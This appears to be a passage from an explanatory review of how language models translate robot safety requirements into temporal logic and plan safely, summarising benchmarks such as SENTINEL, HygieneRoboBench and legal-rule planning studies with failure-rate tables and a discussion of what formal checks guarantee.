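A robot may break a requirement because it has the wrong formula for it, because its plan doesn't satisfy the right formula, or because it carries out a good plan badly. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for each of these failures separately.

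At the first level, the model translates safety requirements from English into temporal logic, and a program checks whether each formula is logically equivalent to one that experts prepared. To prepare the expert formulas, two people labelled types of object with their hazards, and four specialists wrote general templates, such as "if a dangerous appliance is on, it must eventually be off". A program then filled in the templates with the objects in each scene.

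At the second level, the model receives the requirements and writes a plan for a task in VirtualHome, a household simulator. A program then checks the plan against the formulas. At the third level, the model's actions run across 211 scenes in AI2-THOR, a simulator with more physical detail. The program merges several runs of the same task into a tree and checks every branch for violations.

A revised version of the paper includes newer models. These are the failure rates of the five models that went through all three levels:

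| Model | Formula has the wrong meaning | Plan not safe | Execution not safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.4% | 10.1% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.4% | 8.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.8% | 8.8% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | 13.5% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.6% | 3.5% | 65.1% |

The plans look better than the translations because the planning prompts already contained the requirements in temporal logic, so the models did not have to rely on their own formulas. The second column of percentages in the table therefore mostly measures planning errors. When Zhan and colleagues gave the requirements in English instead, the share of plans that were both safe and successful fell by only 0.9 to 4.7 percentage points among four of the stronger models.

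A model that translates a sentence into the wrong formula may therefore still plan acceptably from the sentence itself. A classical planner that takes the model's formula as input uses only the formula, so a translation error does more damage.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that safe planning requires accurate translation, since models that translated well also tended to plan safely. That correlation is weak evidence, because the weak models were bad at everything. Among the strong models, GPT-5.5 translated less accurately than Claude Sonnet 4 but produced slightly more plans that were both safe and successful.

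Forbidden states were harder to translate into formulas than rules about order. GPT-5 got 63.4% of the formulas for forbidden states wrong, but only 0.8% of those for ordering, such as turning an appliance off after use. The gap was smaller for the other strong models. Most of the difficulty came from conditional bans, such as "if the stove is on, paper must not be nearby". A designer therefore can't assume that a model will translate a forbidden state correctly. These results don't test Scheutz and Malle's expectation that people would find states easier to specify than actions.

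This is a reason to put the conditions into the definition of W. The ban is then the unconditional G ¬W, which is the easier kind, and the designer can check one definition by hand instead of many conditional bans.

Even the experts' formulas need to be checked against the goal. In a sample prompt from Zhan and colleagues, the goal is for the oven to be on, but one safety requirement is that an oven that is on must eventually be off. If the requirement is read strictly, no plan that ends at the goal can satisfy it, because the oven would have to be both on and off in the last state. The requirement makes sense only if somebody turns the oven off later.

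Failures during execution have other causes. In one set of tasks, the robot carried a lit candle through a bathroom. GPT-5 completed none of its 100 runs safely, partly because the program that moved the robot did not account for the towels it passed. A better formula would not have helped, since the formula already banned lit candles near flammable things.

Checking runs by formula worked much better than asking another model to judge them. Claude Opus 4.7 missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs when it was the judge. Feedback from the formal check, over up to three revisions, raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for feedback from the model.

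### Robots with and without written rules

If nobody writes a requirement down, the model has to recognise the danger by itself. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, used 12,279 planning tasks to measure how well models do this. In a typical task, the robot must put down a knife, and the instruction mentions a child nearby. Leaving the knife on the table and shutting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but the prompt doesn't list leaving it on the table as dangerous.

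The study compared 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of them, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. The safest, GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting, triggered a danger in nearly one in five working plans. Among open models, those with more parameters were far better at planning but only slightly better at avoiding danger. These models are about a year old, so the exact rates are out of date, but the study shows that models skilled at reaching goals do not necessarily know what to avoid.

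In *HygieneRoboBench*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave their planners the rules, which they based on published studies and public-health guidance. Their 624 household tasks involve contamination that spreads by touch. For example, a dirty tray contaminates a robot's gripper, which then contaminates a spoon, and washing the gripper afterwards doesn't clean the spoon. Three reviewers checked every task.

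In the planner they propose, the language model only reads the request and identifies the goals, objects and time limits. An ordinary program combines these with the written rules, and a constraint solver finds the plan. The planner safely completed the task, or correctly reported that it was impossible, in 94.4% of cases. This result can't be compared directly with Zhang and colleagues' figures, because the tasks and models differ. But it supports a division of labour for W in which people write the definition once and the model only works out what the nurse is asking for.

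### Planning under legal rules

G ¬W has no exceptions, and it doesn't specify what the robot should do once W is true. Legal rules usually cover both. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, use defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another and an obligation can have a fallback. On the ward, a designer could write:

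- The robot must keep W false. If W is true anyway, it must call a nurse.
- During a bag change, W may be true. This rule overrides the first.

Their experiment is simpler. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, and the centre cell is off limits unless a sign is green. If the cube ends up there illegally, the robot must move it out.

The goal is a set of states, as in classical planning, but compliance depends on actions. A plan complies with the law if none of its actions violates it. In the program, an action violates the law if it would push the cube into an illegal position. The planner therefore derives its bans on actions from a forbidden state, much as regression does, except that it predicts each action's effect with a learned model.

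The researchers ran 400 trials for each kind of agent. The agent that discarded illegal actions kept the cube legal in 64.7% of trials, nearly six times as often as an agent without laws, and it reached the goal in 66.2%. Most of the remaining violations came from errors in predicting where the cube would stop. A 4-centimetre safety margin raised compliance to 88.7%, and an agent that used the simulator's true positions reached 93%. The logic took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each action. Wrong facts also triggered the fallback duty. In 68 of the 129 cases where the robot had to leave the centre cell, the cube wasn't there.

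The most relevant result for a designer concerns the meaning of one short rule, "the cube must not be in the centre cell". Waldner and colleagues scored the same trials in four ways:

| What must stay out of the centre cell | Along the whole path | Only where the cube comes to rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the cube's centre point | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| any part of the cube | 65.5% | 83.3% |

The robot did the same things in all four cases, but whether it complied 65.5% or 97.8% of the time depends on how the programmer defines the rule. The person who wrote the sentence may never learn that the programmer had to choose. "Without fluid" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could apply as soon as the drip comes out or only after ten minutes. A robot that changes bags all day would break the rule often under the first definition and never under the second.

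### What a formal check guarantees

A formal check proves that a plan satisfies a formula, given the action descriptions and the starting facts. If the formula is wrong, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't show that the plan meets the intended requirement. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a planner given a wrong specification will follow it and pursue the wrong task.

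The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of requirements. If a model translates each requirement correctly 83% of the time, and the errors are independent, it translates all ten of a set of ten correctly only about 16% of the time. Checking plans against the ten formulas does not improve that figure.

A wrong formula can make harm happen more regularly. A careless planner might occasionally disconnect a drip, but a reliable planner that works with G C and looks for the shortest plan will do so whenever that is the quickest way to reach the goal, and every one of those plans will pass the check.

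The formula therefore needs its own test, and Siu and colleagues' results suggest that reading it is a poor one. It may work better to show a nurse the six possible states in the hydration example and ask her to mark the ones she wants to forbid. If she marks a state with a cup by the bed and no fluid, G C is wrong, and she doesn't have to read the formula to reveal the error. To test timing, she could judge short histories, such as one in which a patient drinks at nine in the morning and gets nothing for the rest of the day.

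A program can choose the cases. Zhan and colleagues use automata to decide whether a model's formula and an expert's formula are equivalent, and the same technique can compare two formulas when nobody knows which is right. A designer could ask a model for five translations and show the nurse a case on which they disagree. This wouldn't catch a mistake that all five share, and such mistakes happen. On the requirement about manual override, four of the six models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested got all five attempts wrong.
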